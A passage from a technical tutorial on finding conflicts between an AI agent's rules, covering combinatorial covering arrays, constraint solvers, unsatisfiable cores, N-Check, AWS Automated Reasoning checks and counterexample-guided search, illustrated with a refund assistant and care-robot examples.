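A *greedy* program adds one row at a time, choosing each to cover as many new combinations as it can. AETG, the Automatic Efficient Test Generator, is a greedy program. It starts each candidate row with a value that occurs in many uncovered combinations, then takes the remaining factors in random order and gives each the value that covers the most new combinations. It makes several candidate rows and keeps the best.

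A greedy choice can increase the total number of tests. After the first three tests in the refund table, the best possible fourth row covers 11 new pairs, one more than test 4 does. That row describes a flagged non-member who asks after 60 days for a refund of up to $200 on an undamaged item, with approval obtainable. But seven pairs then remain, and no row can include more than three of them, so the finished table has seven tests instead of six.

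IPOG builds the table factor by factor instead. For a pairwise table, it works as follows:

1. Start with every possible combination of the first two factors. For membership and the flag, there are three: a member, a flagged non-member, and an unflagged non-member.
2. Add the next factor to the existing rows, choosing for each row the value that covers the most new pairs. If the next factor is the amount, the three rows could get over $200, up to $200 and over $200.
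3. Add rows for the pairs still missing. Here these are a member with up to $200, an unflagged account with up to $200, and a flagged account with over $200. A member can't be flagged, so one new row covers the first two. A flagged non-member with over $200 covers the third, which makes five rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every factor is in the table.

For strength t, the program starts with t factors instead of two. Testers often don't need to run such a program, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes tables built with a version of IPOG. But these tables don't account for world constraints.

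*Simulated annealing* starts with a fixed number of rows, filled more or less at random, and then changes entries one by one. It keeps a change that reduces the number of missing combinations, and sometimes keeps one that increases it, to avoid getting stuck. It accepts these increases less often as the search proceeds. If no combinations are missing at the end, the program tries again with fewer rows. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, used annealing to reduce the smallest known table for ten two-valued factors at strength 6 from 142 rows to 116.

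Exact methods also prove that no smaller table exists, which can take a lot of computation. Hiess and Kampel (2025) showed in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* that 17 two-valued factors at strength 3 need 18 tests. One part of the proof took a computer about 512 days. Researchers had known a table with 18 rows since 1993, so the proof did not reduce the number of tests. For someone testing an agent, an extra row means writing and running one more scenario, so proving that the row is unnecessary is seldom worth the effort.

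### Why constraints have to be enforced during construction

Deleting the rows that can't occur from a published table can destroy its guarantee. The following pairwise table ignores the ban on flagged members. Its columns are, in order: over $200, within 60 days, member, flagged, approval obtainable, damaged. 1 means yes and 0 means no.

```
1 1 1 1 1 1
1 0 1 0 0 1
1 0 0 1 1 0
0 1 1 0 1 0
0 1 0 1 0 1
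0 0 0 0 0 0
```

Only the first row has a flagged member. If the tester deletes that row, the table no longer covers two possible pairs: a request for over $200 within 60 days, and a damaged item with approval obtainable. The remaining tests cannot expose the clash between R1 and R2, because none combines a large refund with a recent delivery. Every pairwise table built without the constraint has at least one row with a flagged member, because it must include that pair.

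In this table the tester could repair the row by making the customer a non-member, which restores both pairs. But when many constraints overlap, a repair may break another constraint or lose another pair. A constraint-aware program instead checks, each time it chooses a value, that the row can still be completed. If a combination can't occur in any row, the program removes it from the list of combinations to cover.

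Some of these combinations are impossible only because of several constraints together. Suppose managers approve refunds only for members. Since flagged customers aren't members, they can't get approval, although neither constraint alone rules this out. A program that didn't detect this would keep searching for a test that can't exist.

Constraints also make the smallest table harder to find. In *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that the pairwise problem for two-valued factors goes from easy to NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method is fast in every case. Forbidding a pair can raise or lower the minimum number of rows, because it leaves one fewer combination to cover but also restricts which values the rows can use. In their example with five factors, the smallest table has six rows when one pair is forbidden, five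 when a second is added, and six again when a third is added.

They prove that if two values can never occur together, at least one row must contain neither. In the refund table, two of the six rows have members and three have flagged accounts, which leaves one row with neither, the minimum allowed.

Serra and colleagues' exact method uses integer programming, a technique for optimising over whole-number choices. It starts with as many rows as the unconstrained problem needs and tries to assign each factor a compatible column of values. If this fails, it adds a row and tries again. If it succeeds, it removes rows until the assignment fails. A faster, heuristic version first sets how many times each value should occur, then searches for columns that fit.

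They tested these methods on 300 random problems with 10 to 50 two-valued factors and 1 to 80 forbidden pairs, with a 30-minute limit for each. Of these problems, 76 were infeasible. The heuristic found a table of the smallest possible size in every case that the exact methods solved, and it solved more than twice as many problems. Compared with simulated annealing, it found a smaller table in 26 cases and never a larger one, but it ran out of time in 13 cases and annealing in one. These results suggest that a tester loses little by using a heuristic. But they cover only pairwise tables, and the R1–R2 clash requires a table of strength 4.

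### How high a strength to choose

The usual case for low strengths comes from studies of software failures. In the early 2000s, Richard Kuhn of NIST and his co-authors examined fault reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database, among other systems. They worked out how many input values had to coincide to trigger each fault. Qin and colleagues summarise the results as ranges across the systems:

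| Values that must coincide | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29–82% |
| 2 | 6–47% |
| 3 | 2–19% |
| 4 | 1–7% |
| more than 4 | smaller still |

On these figures, pairwise testing could detect over 70% of the faults and strength 3 about 90%. Qin and colleagues also cite a similar study in which strength 6 was enough to detect nearly all faults. The first row of the table varies greatly between systems, so an average is a poor guide to any particular program. The data may also make faults look simpler than they are, since people are less likely to encounter and report a fault that requires a rare coincidence.

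It is doubtful whether these percentages apply to rule conflicts. Faulty code may run only when several conditions hold, just as a rule applies only in certain circumstances, but a conflict usually requires the conditions of several rules to hold at once. R1 and R2 are both simple, but they contribute two conditions each and share none, so four circumstances have to coincide. If r rules conflict and each depends on at most c circumstances, up to r × c circumstances may have to coincide. Shared conditions reduce this number. R3, R4 and R5 clash whenever the account is flagged, so even strength 1 is sure to expose the conflict.

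Exceptions and alternative actions increase the number of circumstances that must coincide for rules to conflict. If the assistant could satisfy R1 by passing the customer to a colleague, R1 would clash with R2 only when no colleague was on duty, which is a fifth circumstance. A rulebook with more exceptions and alternatives has fewer situations in which none of them applies, but finding those situations requires tests of higher strength.

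No published study appears to have measured how many circumstances must coincide before a language-model agent's rules conflict. The closest evidence is Feng and colleagues' incomplete set of 20 situational conflicts. Each involves two or three environmental conditions, so a covering array of strength 3 would include those combinations. But some conflicts also depend on the time between events, which a covering array includes only if the tester makes it a factor.

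Researchers have begun to use combinatorial tests on AI systems, but for other purposes. *TestifAI* (2026) discusses covering arrays as a way to combine disturbances to a neural network's input at different levels of severity. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, uses combinations of four features as a baseline for its own search. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) is closer to testing agents because it examines unsafe tool calls. Increasing the number of generated tests from 10 to 100 revealed more unsafe patterns that existing benchmarks had missed, with diminishing returns. The experiment varied only the number of tests, so it doesn't show how many circumstances each unsafe pattern required.

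A tester who can't run a full table at strength 4 can still calculate how many of its four-value combinations the existing tests cover. The six pairwise tests for the refund assistant cover 88 of the 216 possible combinations, or 41%. Qin and colleagues investigated whether this kind of coverage predicts how many faults a set of tests will find. They used eight open-source programs, including the Linux kernel, and more than 270,000 sets of 2 to 50 tests. Five of the programs had artificial faults and three had real ones.

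Qin and colleagues concluded that coverage was a valid predictor of fault detection, but its accuracy varied widely. For randomly generated tests that varied all of a program's listed options, coverage accounted for 89% of the variation in fault detection in the text editor sed, but 25% in the build tool make. Part of the association may arise because larger test sets both cover more combinations and find more faults. Measures of how much the tests differ from one another generally took less computation than coverage.

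The strength doesn't have to be the same for all factors. For the refund assistant, a tester could include all 16 combinations of the four factors that appear in R1 and R2, and choose the flag and the damage in each row so that every possible pair is also covered. This takes 16 tests instead of 21 and is still certain to include both conflicts. But the tester has to read the rules correctly to know which factors belong together. Someone who took R1 to mean that the refund can wait for a manager's approval would see no reason to combine those four factors.

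## Asking a constraint solver for a conflicting situation

A constraint solver can work out from the formal rules which circumstances to combine, so the tester doesn't have to guess which factors belong together or choose a strength. But the solver uses only the formal rules, so any mistake in translating the original rules also affects the situations it finds.

The usual tool is an *SMT solver* (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories"). It takes a list of variables, which can stand for true-or-false facts, numbers or other data, and a list of conditions on them. It returns one of three results. "Satisfiable" comes with values that meet all the conditions at once. "Unsatisfiable" means the solver has proved that no such values exist. "Unknown" means it could not determine whether such values exist. Z3 and cvc5 are two widely used SMT solvers.

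### The query for the refund assistant

Let W(s) mean that situation s satisfies the world constraints, and let Rᵢ(s, a) mean that answer a complies with rule i in that situation. The tester wants a situation s for which the following holds:

> W(s) ∧ for every a in A(s): ¬(R₁(s, a) ∧ … ∧ Rₙ(s, a))

The refund assistant has so few kinds of answer that the tester can list them. It can pay, refuse citing the flag, or refuse citing another reason, which is true if the account isn't flagged. A refusal without a reason always breaks R4, so it never helps the assistant follow all its rules.

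| Answer | When it breaks a rule |
|---|---|
| Pay | the account is flagged (R3), or the amount is over $200 and approval is unobtainable (R2) |
| Refuse and cite the flag | always (R5) |
| Refuse and cite another reason | the account is flagged (R4), or a member asks within 60 days (R1) |

A situation is a conflict if every answer breaks a rule. The second answer always breaks one, so only the other two need conditions. The whole query is short in SMT-LIB, the input language that most SMT solvers share. SMT-LIB puts each operator before its arguments.

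```
(declare-const amount Int)
(declare-const days Int)
(declare-const member Bool)
(declare-const flagged Bool)
(declare-const approval Bool)

(assert (and (> amount 0) (>= days 0)))
(assert (not (and flagged member)))                      ; world constraint
(assert (or flagged (and (> amount 200) (not approval)))) ; paying fails
(assert (or flagged (and member (<= days 60))))           ; refusing fails

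(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

One valid result is amount = 201, days = 0, member = true, flagged = false, approval = false. In this witness, a member asks for a $201 refund on the day of delivery, and no manager can approve it. The six pairwise tests missed this conflict between R1 and R2. The query omits damage because no rule refers to it, whereas a covering array varies every factor in its table.

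### Finding the rules to blame

The witness shows that a conflict exists but doesn't identify the rules involved. To find them, the tester fixes the situation, labels each rule, and asks the solver for an answer that complies with all of them. Since there is none, the solver returns "unsatisfiable". It can also return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the conditions that cannot all hold together. Feng and colleagues give an example in which the conditions A > B, B > C, C > 5 and "A is not greater than C" are incompatible. The core leaves out C > 5 because the other three conditions contradict each other without it.

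A core may include rules that aren't needed for the conflict. For the $201 refund, a solver could return R1, R2 and R4. The tester removes one rule at a time and repeats the query. Without R4 there is still no compliant answer, so the tester drops it. Without R1 the assistant can refuse, and without R2 it can pay, so the tester keeps both. R1 and R2 are therefore a minimal conflicting set. Reducing a core of n rules takes at most n further queries, which are easy because the situation is fixed. If a situation contains several minimal conflicting sets, the order of removal determines which one the tester finds.

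A tester following this procedure can blame the wrong rule if the formulas are careless. Suppose a flagged non-member wants $350 back and no manager is available. R3, R4 and R5 cause the conflict. But if the translator wrote R4 as "a refused customer with a flagged account must hear about the flag", removing R3 doesn't resolve the conflict, because R2 still forbids the payment, R5 forbids mentioning the flag, and the formula for R4 allows no other reason. The tester would discard R3 and blame R2, R4 and R5. The flag is the reason for the refusal only because of R3. Without R3, the assistant could truthfully cite the missing approval, so the formula for R4 should require the flag as the reason only while R3 is in force.

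### Getting a different conflict each time

To find another conflict, the tester adds a condition that excludes the first witness and runs the solver again. It is better to exclude the combination of circumstances that caused the conflict than only the witness's exact values, because otherwise the next result might be the same request but for $202.

The tester can find this combination by removing facts from the witness, just as with the rules. The tester first replaces the exact numbers with the conditions that appear in the rules, so $201 becomes "over $200" and day 0 becomes "within 60 days". The tester then drops one fact at a time and checks whether the remaining facts still guarantee a conflict. "Unflagged" can be dropped because membership implies it, but the other four facts have to stay: over $200, within 60 days, a member, and no approval obtainable.

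With that combination excluded, the solver has to return a flagged account, a witness that reduces to a single fact, the flag. Once the tester also excludes flagged accounts, the solver returns "unsatisfiable". The two witnesses therefore represent all 18 conflicting situations, and the last query proves that the formal rules contain no other conflicts. The proof covers every amount and every day, not just the two values of each in the factor table.

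The tester could instead exclude further conflicts between R1 and R2 by requiring that some answer satisfy both. In a large rulebook, the solver then finds other sets of conflicting rules sooner. But it no longer returns other situations in which R1 and R2 conflict, and these may need a different repair.

### Why "for every answer" is hard

You can easily check a proposed solution to an ordinary satisfiability problem by putting the values into the conditions. A proposed conflict is harder to check because it is correct only if every possible answer fails, so you have to search for one that succeeds. With true-or-false variables, ordinary satisfiability is NP-complete. Finding a conflict is among the hardest problems in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, and theorists widely believe that these are harder than NP-complete problems.

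Listing the possible answers removes the difficulty by replacing "for every answer" with one condition per answer. This works for three answers but not for long sequences of actions. An agent that makes 16 calls, each to one of ten tools, has 10¹⁶ possible sequences, before counting the different inputs to each call. A tester then needs a loop that proposes a situation, searches for an answer that complies with all the rules, and uses any such answer to guide the next proposal.

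SMT solvers accept "for every" in their input, but they often fail to reach a result. In *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers*, Mohamed, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave several solvers 20 seconds for each of 1,362 formulas derived from SLEEC rules. Given the formulas in standard logic, Z3 solved all 158 unsatisfiable ones but only 282 of the 1,204 satisfiable ones. LEGOS, a solver built for this kind of formula, solved all 1,362. A version of cvc5 that restricts "for every" to the members of finite sets left only 35 undecided. Whether a solver reaches a result can therefore depend as much on how the query is written as on the rules.

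### Why overlapping triggers are not enough

Checking only whether two rules with opposing demands can both apply at once is an ordinary satisfiability problem, but it gives false alarms. For example, R1 and R2 both apply to a member's timely request for $350, even if a manager can approve it and the assistant can therefore follow both rules. R4 and R5 also look opposed, since one requires a reason and the other forbids a particular one. Both apply to every refused customer, but they conflict only if the flag is the reason. The check also misses conflicts among three rules because it only examines pairs.

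Missing facts about the world cause further false alarms, such as the impossible clash between R1 and R3. *Denotational Semantics for ODRL* (Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, 2026) deals with them by adding a third verdict, "unknown". ODRL is a standard language for policies on the use of digital material. In the paper's example, a Bavarian library permits manuscripts in German to be used non-commercially within Europe, and a French archive requests access for research, in French. The locations are compatible because France is in Europe, but the languages conflict. The verdict on purpose is "unknown" because the vocabulary used in the paper doesn't specify whether scientific research is non-commercial.

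Someone testing an agent would ask the shop about an "unknown" verdict rather than raise an alarm. But Mustafa and colleagues assume that properties are independent of each other, so their method couldn't express "flagged accounts are not members". It also checks only whether two conditions can hold together, not whether a whole rule applies. Within those limits it seems dependable, since Z3 and a theorem prover called Vampire agreed on all 154 test problems.

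### N-Check: finding conflicts between deadlines

The refund assistant makes a single decision, but many rules have deadlines. An "answer" is then everything the agent does from now on, and nobody can list all the possibilities. *N-Check*, which Feng and colleagues used to find the conflicts between curtain rules, doesn't need such a list because each SLEEC rule either requires an event within an unbroken period or forbids it throughout one. If a ban covers all the time left for a required event, the agent cannot obey both rules. A solver can search for this situation directly.

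An *obligation* is what a rule requires or forbids once its trigger has occurred. N-Check distinguishes several states of an obligation:

- An obligation is *active* if its rule has triggered it and the agent has neither fulfilled nor broken it.
- An active obligation is *forced* if the agent has no usable alternative, such as an "otherwise" clause, so that breaking it would break a rule.
- An active obligation is *blocked* if a forced obligation makes it impossible to fulfil.

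Let D⁺ be the deadline for a required event and D⁻ the time at which a ban on the same event ends. If both obligations are active and forced, they block each other when

> D⁺ ≤ D⁻.

In the earlier curtain example, the 40-minute deadline after the support call at minute 1 gives D⁺ = 41, and the 30-minute ban after the request at minute 11 gives D⁻ = 41. Neither rule has a fallback, so both obligations are forced, and each blocks the other. If the call comes at minute c and the request at minute q, the inequality becomes c + 40 ≤ q + 30, or q ≥ c + 10. The rules therefore conflict whenever the request comes at least ten minutes after the call, provided the curtains are still closed and the deadline hasn't passed. The solver finds suitable times itself, whereas a covering array would need the gap between the events as a factor, with at least one value of ten minutes or more.

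The same calculation applies to the care robot's smoke-alarm conflict. In the version by Calinescu and colleagues, if the user falls and does not assent to a call, the robot is banned from calling the emergency services for four minutes. A smoke alarm requires it to call them within two minutes. If the alarm sounds within two minutes after the fall, the ban covers all the time allowed for the call. They suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that it ends before any such call is due. This removes the conflict, but it also lets the robot call for help one minute after a fallen user refuses it, even if there is no fire. Keeping the four-minute ban with an exception for fires would preserve more of the user's choice.

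Fallbacks make the calculation harder. If the rule about support calls ended with "otherwise inform the carer", the robot could keep the curtains closed and inform the carer, so it would no longer be forced to open them. Whether an obligation is forced depends on whether its fallbacks are blocked, which depends on whether other obligations are forced. Writing out all these dependencies in advance would make the formula grow exponentially with the number of obligations. N-Check instead adds each definition only when the solver needs it.

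LEGOS, the solver that N-Check uses, must handle an unlimited number of possible events. Mohamed and colleagues explain that it starts with a small set of events and gives Z3 two simplified versions of the problem, one stricter than the original and one more lenient. The original has a solution if the strict version does, and has none if the lenient version has none. Otherwise, LEGOS adds the events that seem to be missing and tries again.

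### What N-Check guarantees and what it misses

Feng and colleagues show that N-Check is *sound*, meaning that every conflict it reports is a real conflict between the formal rules. They argue by contradiction. Suppose a rule requires an event whose obligation is blocked and has no usable fallback, but the agent still complies with the whole rulebook. The event must then occur by its deadline. But a forced ban lasts at least until that deadline, so the event violates the ban and therefore breaks a rule. The argument for a blocked ban is similar.

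The proof covers the method, but the program can still contain mistakes. When Mohamed and colleagues compared results from different solvers, they found several errors in how the SLEEC tool translated rules into logic, including one that arose when two variables had the same name. They fixed these errors, along with others in cvc5. A tester can guard against such errors by checking separately that every continuation of each witness fails, at least in cases small enough to work through by hand.

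N-Check doesn't find every conflict, because it considers only the obligations that are active when the rule is triggered. An agent's later duties can create new bans. Feng and colleagues call the resulting conflicts *transitive*. For example, suppose a user's request for open curtains triggers three rules, and a fourth applies later:

1. Open the curtains within ten minutes of the request.
2. Keep them closed for the first four minutes.
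3. Start dressing the user within three minutes of the request.
4. Once dressing starts, keep the curtains closed for ten minutes.

When the request is made, the only active ban ends at minute 4, before the deadline at minute 10, so N-Check detects no obstacle to opening the curtains. But the robot has to start dressing the user by minute 3, and the ban that follows lasts at least until minute 10, so the request alone has already made a violation unavoidable.

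N-Check can still report a conflict later, when dressing starts, because the new ban is then active. The earlier moment is more useful to a tester, since the scenario should begin before the robot has made any choices. To detect the conflict at that earlier moment, a solver would have to check every time at which the robot might start dressing the user, which brings back the "for every" that N-Check was designed to avoid.

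### Results on nine rulebooks

The nine projects in Feng and colleagues' evaluation had between 15 and 39 rules each. The times below were measured on a laptop with 8 GB of memory and include N-Check's other checks, such as the one for redundant rules.

| Project | Rules | Situational conflicts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, a home-assistance robot | 39 | 3 | 30.0 |
| ASPEN, a forest-protection agent | 15 | 3 | 25.3 |
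| AutoCar, cars that give way to emergency vehicles | 19 | 4 | 27.7 |
| BSN, a health monitor | 29 | 0 | 46.0 |
| DressAssist, a dressing robot | 31 | 1 | 20.3 |
| CSI-Cobot, a factory robot | 20 | 0 | 25.3 |
| DAISY, a hospital triage system | 26 | 1 | 30.4 |
| DPA, a checker of data-processing agreements | 26 | 0 | 21.4 |
| SafeSCAD, a monitor of drivers' attention | 28 | 8 | 42.4 |

The people who wrote the rules judged all 20 situational conflicts to be real. The number of rules was a poor predictor of the number of conflicts, since the forest agent's 15 rules contained as many conflicts as the home robot's 39.

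The paper's abstract gives 62 issues of all kinds, but its results table adds up to 68 real issues and six false alarms. All six false alarms came from a different check, for harmful behaviour that the rules fail to prevent. Someone has to describe the harm first, and some descriptions were too broad.

None of the conflicts N-Check reported was a false alarm, which is good evidence that its reports are worth reading. We don't know how many conflicts it missed, because nobody had a complete list for comparison. The people who judged the reports also co-wrote the paper, but they had no part in developing the method. They said they would have preferred to use the tool instead of reviewing manually, which would have saved them at least ten hours.

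Others have since used the tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, on a system that monitors patients. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a conflict that arises when a new consent profile takes effect during outdoor tracking. The new profile forbids the tracking, but stopping it would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient's vital signs. A test can expose this conflict only if the tracking begins under the old profile.

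### Making the results understandable

A solver's output is hard to read, but people must understand a conflict before they can resolve it or turn it into a scenario. After finding a conflicting situation, N-Check adds it to the rules as facts and has the solver prove that no compliant continuation exists. It then traces the proof back to the original text. Its report lists the events with their times, names the blocked response, and highlights the clauses that caused the conflict.

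Early users complained that the report also listed the value of every measure at every moment, most of which were irrelevant. Kolyakov and colleagues changed it to show only the measures that appear in the conditions of the conflicting rules. For one conflict, this reduced the list from 21 measures to three. They tested both versions with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. Each took between 23% and 60% less time to resolve a conflict with the new version. But only four people took part, each resolved different conflicts with the two versions, and the new version also completed rules automatically as users typed.

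*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to explain conflicts. The tool builds on an older checker rather than N-Check, and this checker compares SLEEC rules only in pairs. It shows a conflict only as a sequence of event names and clock ticks. The language model receives this sequence, the rules and a description of the system, then describes the scenario in ordinary English and suggests two repairs.

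They tested the tool with two groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had up to 25 minutes to repair a set of rules with planted errors, first with the language model and then, on a different set, without it.

| Rule set | With the language model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Home robot | 4 of 4 repaired in 12.5 minutes | 2 of 4 when time ran out |
| Forest drone | 4 of 4 repaired in 25 minutes | 2 of 4 when time ran out |

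The language model probably helped, but two groups are too few to estimate by how much. A repair counted as successful if the checker found no further conflict, which is easiest to achieve by deleting a rule. Kleijwegt and colleagues don't report whether the repaired rules still expressed what the experts wanted. The language model explains a conflict that the checker has already established, so a poor explanation may confuse the reader but cannot produce a false conflict.

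### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses similar methods in a commercial service called Automated Reasoning checks, which turns a company's policy document into variables and formal rules, then checks a chatbot's replies against them. According to AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, the service can generate scenarios from the rules, starting with those most likely to reveal a mistake. In one example scenario, a full-time employee who joined three months ago is eligible for parental leave. A person marks each scenario as realistic or wrong and can explain why, and the service proposes changes to the rules. Users can view the scenario as SMT-LIB code.

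Each of these scenarios has an outcome that satisfies all the rules, so it reveals rules that are missing or too permissive, not a conflict between rules. At the refund shop, for example, a non-member might get $150 back on day 300. None of the five rules forbids this, which may surprise the owner.

The service looks for conflicts separately, in a quality report on the policy. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of one rule that makes full-time employees eligible for leave and another that makes anyone with six months' service or less ineligible. Under these rules, a full-time employee with three months' service is both eligible and ineligible. If someone asks the chatbot about such a case, the check returns "impossible" and lists the contradictory rules.

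AWS suggests merging the two rules into one, under which full-time employees with more than six months' service are eligible. This removes the conflict but also the ban on new employees. The merged rule specifies who is eligible and leaves everyone else undecided, so the policy no longer excludes a part-time employee with three months' service. It would be safer to keep the ban and add an exception to the first rule for new employees. Rerunning the scenario generator after the merge could reveal the problem, since a scenario with an eligible new employee would now be consistent with the rules.

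AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced a feature that finds the changes a policy needs to pass the customer's own tests. This saves effort, but a policy can pass every test and still contain a conflict that no test covers. If a policy is too complex for the service to process, AWS recommends simplifying its rules or splitting it into smaller policies. Splitting makes each check easier, but a solver that receives one part at a time cannot find a conflict between rules in different parts.

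## Counterexample-guided search for situations with no compliant answer

Counterexample-guided search can find a conflict even when an agent has too many possible answers to list in a solver query. One solver proposes a situation, and a second searches for an answer that obeys every rule there. If the second solver finds one, the rules don't conflict in that situation, and the first solver may then propose only situations in which that answer breaks a rule. If the second solver proves that no answer obeys every rule, the situation is a witness to a conflict.

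### The loop on the refund example

The loop needs only the formal rules and the world constraints:

```
constraints := the world constraints
repeat:
    s := a situation that meets all constraints      (first solver)
    if there is no such s: stop, the rules have no conflict
    a := an answer that obeys every rule in s        (second solver)
    if there is no such a: stop, s is a witness
    add to constraints: "answer a breaks a rule"
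```

In the last line, a is one specific answer, so the new constraint is an ordinary condition on the situation:

> ¬(R₁(s, a) ∧ … ∧ Rₙ(s, a))

The new constraint excludes the situation the first solver just proposed and every other situation in which the same answer would comply. Neither solver ever receives a condition containing "for every".

For the refund assistant, a run could go like this:

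| Round | Proposed situation | Compliant answer | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | non-member, unflagged, $40, day 90, no approval obtainable | pay | the account is flagged, or the amount is over $200 and approval is unobtainable |
| 2 | non-member, unflagged, $350, day 90, no approval obtainable | refuse and cite another reason | the account is flagged, or a member asks within 60 days |
| 3 | member, unflagged, $350, day 20, no approval obtainable | none | |

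The third situation exposes the conflict between R1 and R2. The two constraints are the conditions "paying fails" and "refusing fails" from the SMT-LIB query, but this time nobody had to write them out. The loop would have stopped in round 2 if the first solver had proposed a flagged account, which meets the first constraint and exposes the conflict between R3, R4 and R5.

The loop can also detect the dressing robot's delayed conflict, which N-Check misses when the request is made. The first solver proposes the request, and the second looks for times to start dressing the user and to open the curtains. No pair of times obeys all four rules, so the request is already a witness.

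### A method for writing programs

The loop comes from program synthesis, in which software completes or writes a program to match a specification. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) presented a language that lets programmers leave holes for a solver to fill. For example, a programmer who wants to isolate the rightmost 0 in a binary word might remember the form `~(x + ?) & (x + ?)` but not the two missing numbers, 0 and 1. One solver chooses numbers that work for a single random input. A second solver looks for an input on which the completed program gives the wrong result. If it finds one, the first solver chooses again, and the new numbers must also work for that input. In the largest test, the solvers completed an implementation of the AES encryption standard in about an hour.

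Researchers call this method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. In a search for conflicts, the situation replaces the missing numbers, and the agent's answer replaces the input. A situation is a conflict if no answer obeys all the rules, just as a program is correct if no input makes it fail.

### When the loop ends

*Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) notes that every round excludes at least one candidate, so the loop must end if there are finitely many possible situations. It must also end if there are finitely many answers, because no answer can come up twice. A tester can therefore guarantee that the loop ends by limiting the length of the conversation and the range of every number. If the first solver then runs out of situations, the formal rules have no conflict within those limits. The result is inconclusive if the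 tester stops the loop before it ends.

The number of rounds depends on how many situations each answer excludes. *Timed Orchestration of Component-based Systems* (Cheng, Aştefănoaei and colleagues, 2015) uses the loop to set the timing of machines on production lines. Its example is a search for a whole number x from 0 to 100 such that x − y ≥ 80 for every y between 10 and 20. Only 100 works, and trying every number in order would reach it last. In the loop, 0 fails for y = 10, which adds the constraint x − 10 ≥ 80, so the search skips to 90. If the next counterexample is y = 20, the search skips to 100.

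Returning y = 20 as the counterexample in the first round would have saved a step, so the second solver's choice of counterexample can affect how quickly the loop finishes. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, proved that always returning the smallest counterexample doesn't change which programs the loop can synthesise, but their result doesn't cover speed.

In the worst case, each answer excludes only one situation. Suppose the refund assistant may make up to two payments per conversation, and the translator wrote R2 to limit each payment instead of the total. A member asks for $350 on day 20, and no manager is available. The second solver finds a compliant answer, two payments of $175, which also reveals a loophole in the formal R2. The next situation must rule out that answer, and a refund of $350.01 does so because the two payments no longer add up to the full amount.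 The second solver then finds $175.00 and $175.01, and so on. The loop could go through all 20,000 amounts from $200.01 to $400.00 before it reached $400.01, where a conflict exists.

The remedy is to turn the specific answer into a general one. Dutertre, in *Solving Exists/Forall Problems With Yices*, describes how the SMT solver Yices can do this for linear conditions on real numbers. It finds the tightest lower and upper limits on a number in the answer and replaces the number with their midpoint, written as a formula. For the $350 refund, the first payment must be at least the total minus $200, or the second would be too large, and it can be at most $200. The midpoint is

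> ((total − 200) + 200) / 2 = total / 2.

The answer becomes "pay half, then pay the other half", which complies for every total up to $400, so one constraint now excludes all those totals. But if each payment must be in whole cents, this answer fails for totals with an odd number of cents. Dutertre left whole-number arithmetic for later work.

Without a limit on the number of payments or the size of the refund, the loop would never end. Three payments cover any total up to $600, four cover up to $800, and the second solver can always add another payment. Dutertre gives a more abstract example of the same problem, a search for a number smaller than every other number.

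On small problems, the loop often needs few rounds. Dutertre compared two implementations on nine problems, and neither took more than 111 rounds on any of them. Cheng and colleagues' program took about two to five rounds to find a suitable value, up to 1,000, for one setting of a temperature controller.

### Forcing: a conflict in the first turn

Shashank's Formal Context Protocol (FCP) applies the loop to whole sequences of events. Its definition of a conflict separates inputs, which come from the environment, from outputs, which the agent or program chooses:

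A finite sequence of inputs is a conflict if every sequence of outputs breaks some rule while all assumptions about the environment still hold.

For an agent, the inputs include the customer's messages and tool call results, and each step is one conversation turn. The assumptions work like world constraints. In the refund shop, a sequence that begins with a flagged member would not count, because an assumption fails before any rule does.

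Shashank calls the direct search for such a sequence *forcing*. The first solver proposes a sequence of inputs, and the second looks for outputs that obey every rule. FCP also builds candidates from the circumstances that trigger each rule, from pairs of requirements, and from example scenarios. It extends each candidate by one step more than the longest time limit in the rules, because the agent may not have broken any rule when one is triggered, even if every continuation leads to a violation.

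Shashank tested forcing on a returns assistant for an online store, with seven tools, a "Talk to a human" button and eleven rules. One rule requires the assistant to hand the customer over as soon as they press the button. Another requires it to ask whether there is anything else before it ends the conversation. The search found in 0.18 seconds that the assistant cannot obey both rules if the customer presses the button in the first turn. Shashank had planted this conflict, and a single button press exposes it, so the search time is a poor guide to how long harder cases would take.

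A conflict in a prompt for a product-launch email involved more rules. The prompt required a greeting, three sentences about features, a sentence about a benefit after each, and a body of fewer than seven sentences. If the greeting counts as part of the body, the body has 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 sentences, one too many. FCP proved in 12 seconds that no email could satisfy the prompt under this reading. It also identified a minimal conflicting set of six instructions, which comparing instructions in pairs would have missed.

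### Pairs of calls on either side of a threshold

Forcing struggles when the inputs are numbers with a wide range. Shashank reports that it doesn't converge on such inputs, and one of the code tasks shows why a different search is useful. A store wants a function that calculates what a customer pays at checkout. Two of its seven rules are:

- Shipping is free for orders of $50 or more.
- Adding items to the cart never lowers the amount charged.

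A $49.99 order costs $54.98 with shipping. Adding one cent of goods makes shipping free and lowers the total to $50.00. Neither order is a problem alone, because the second rule compares two calls to the function. A tester using a covering array would need the previous subtotal as a factor.

Random tests would rarely find this conflict. With a $4.99 fee on every smaller order and no discounts, the two subtotals must lie on opposite sides of $50 and differ by at most $4.98. Among all pairs of different subtotals up to $100, only about one in 400 meets both conditions.

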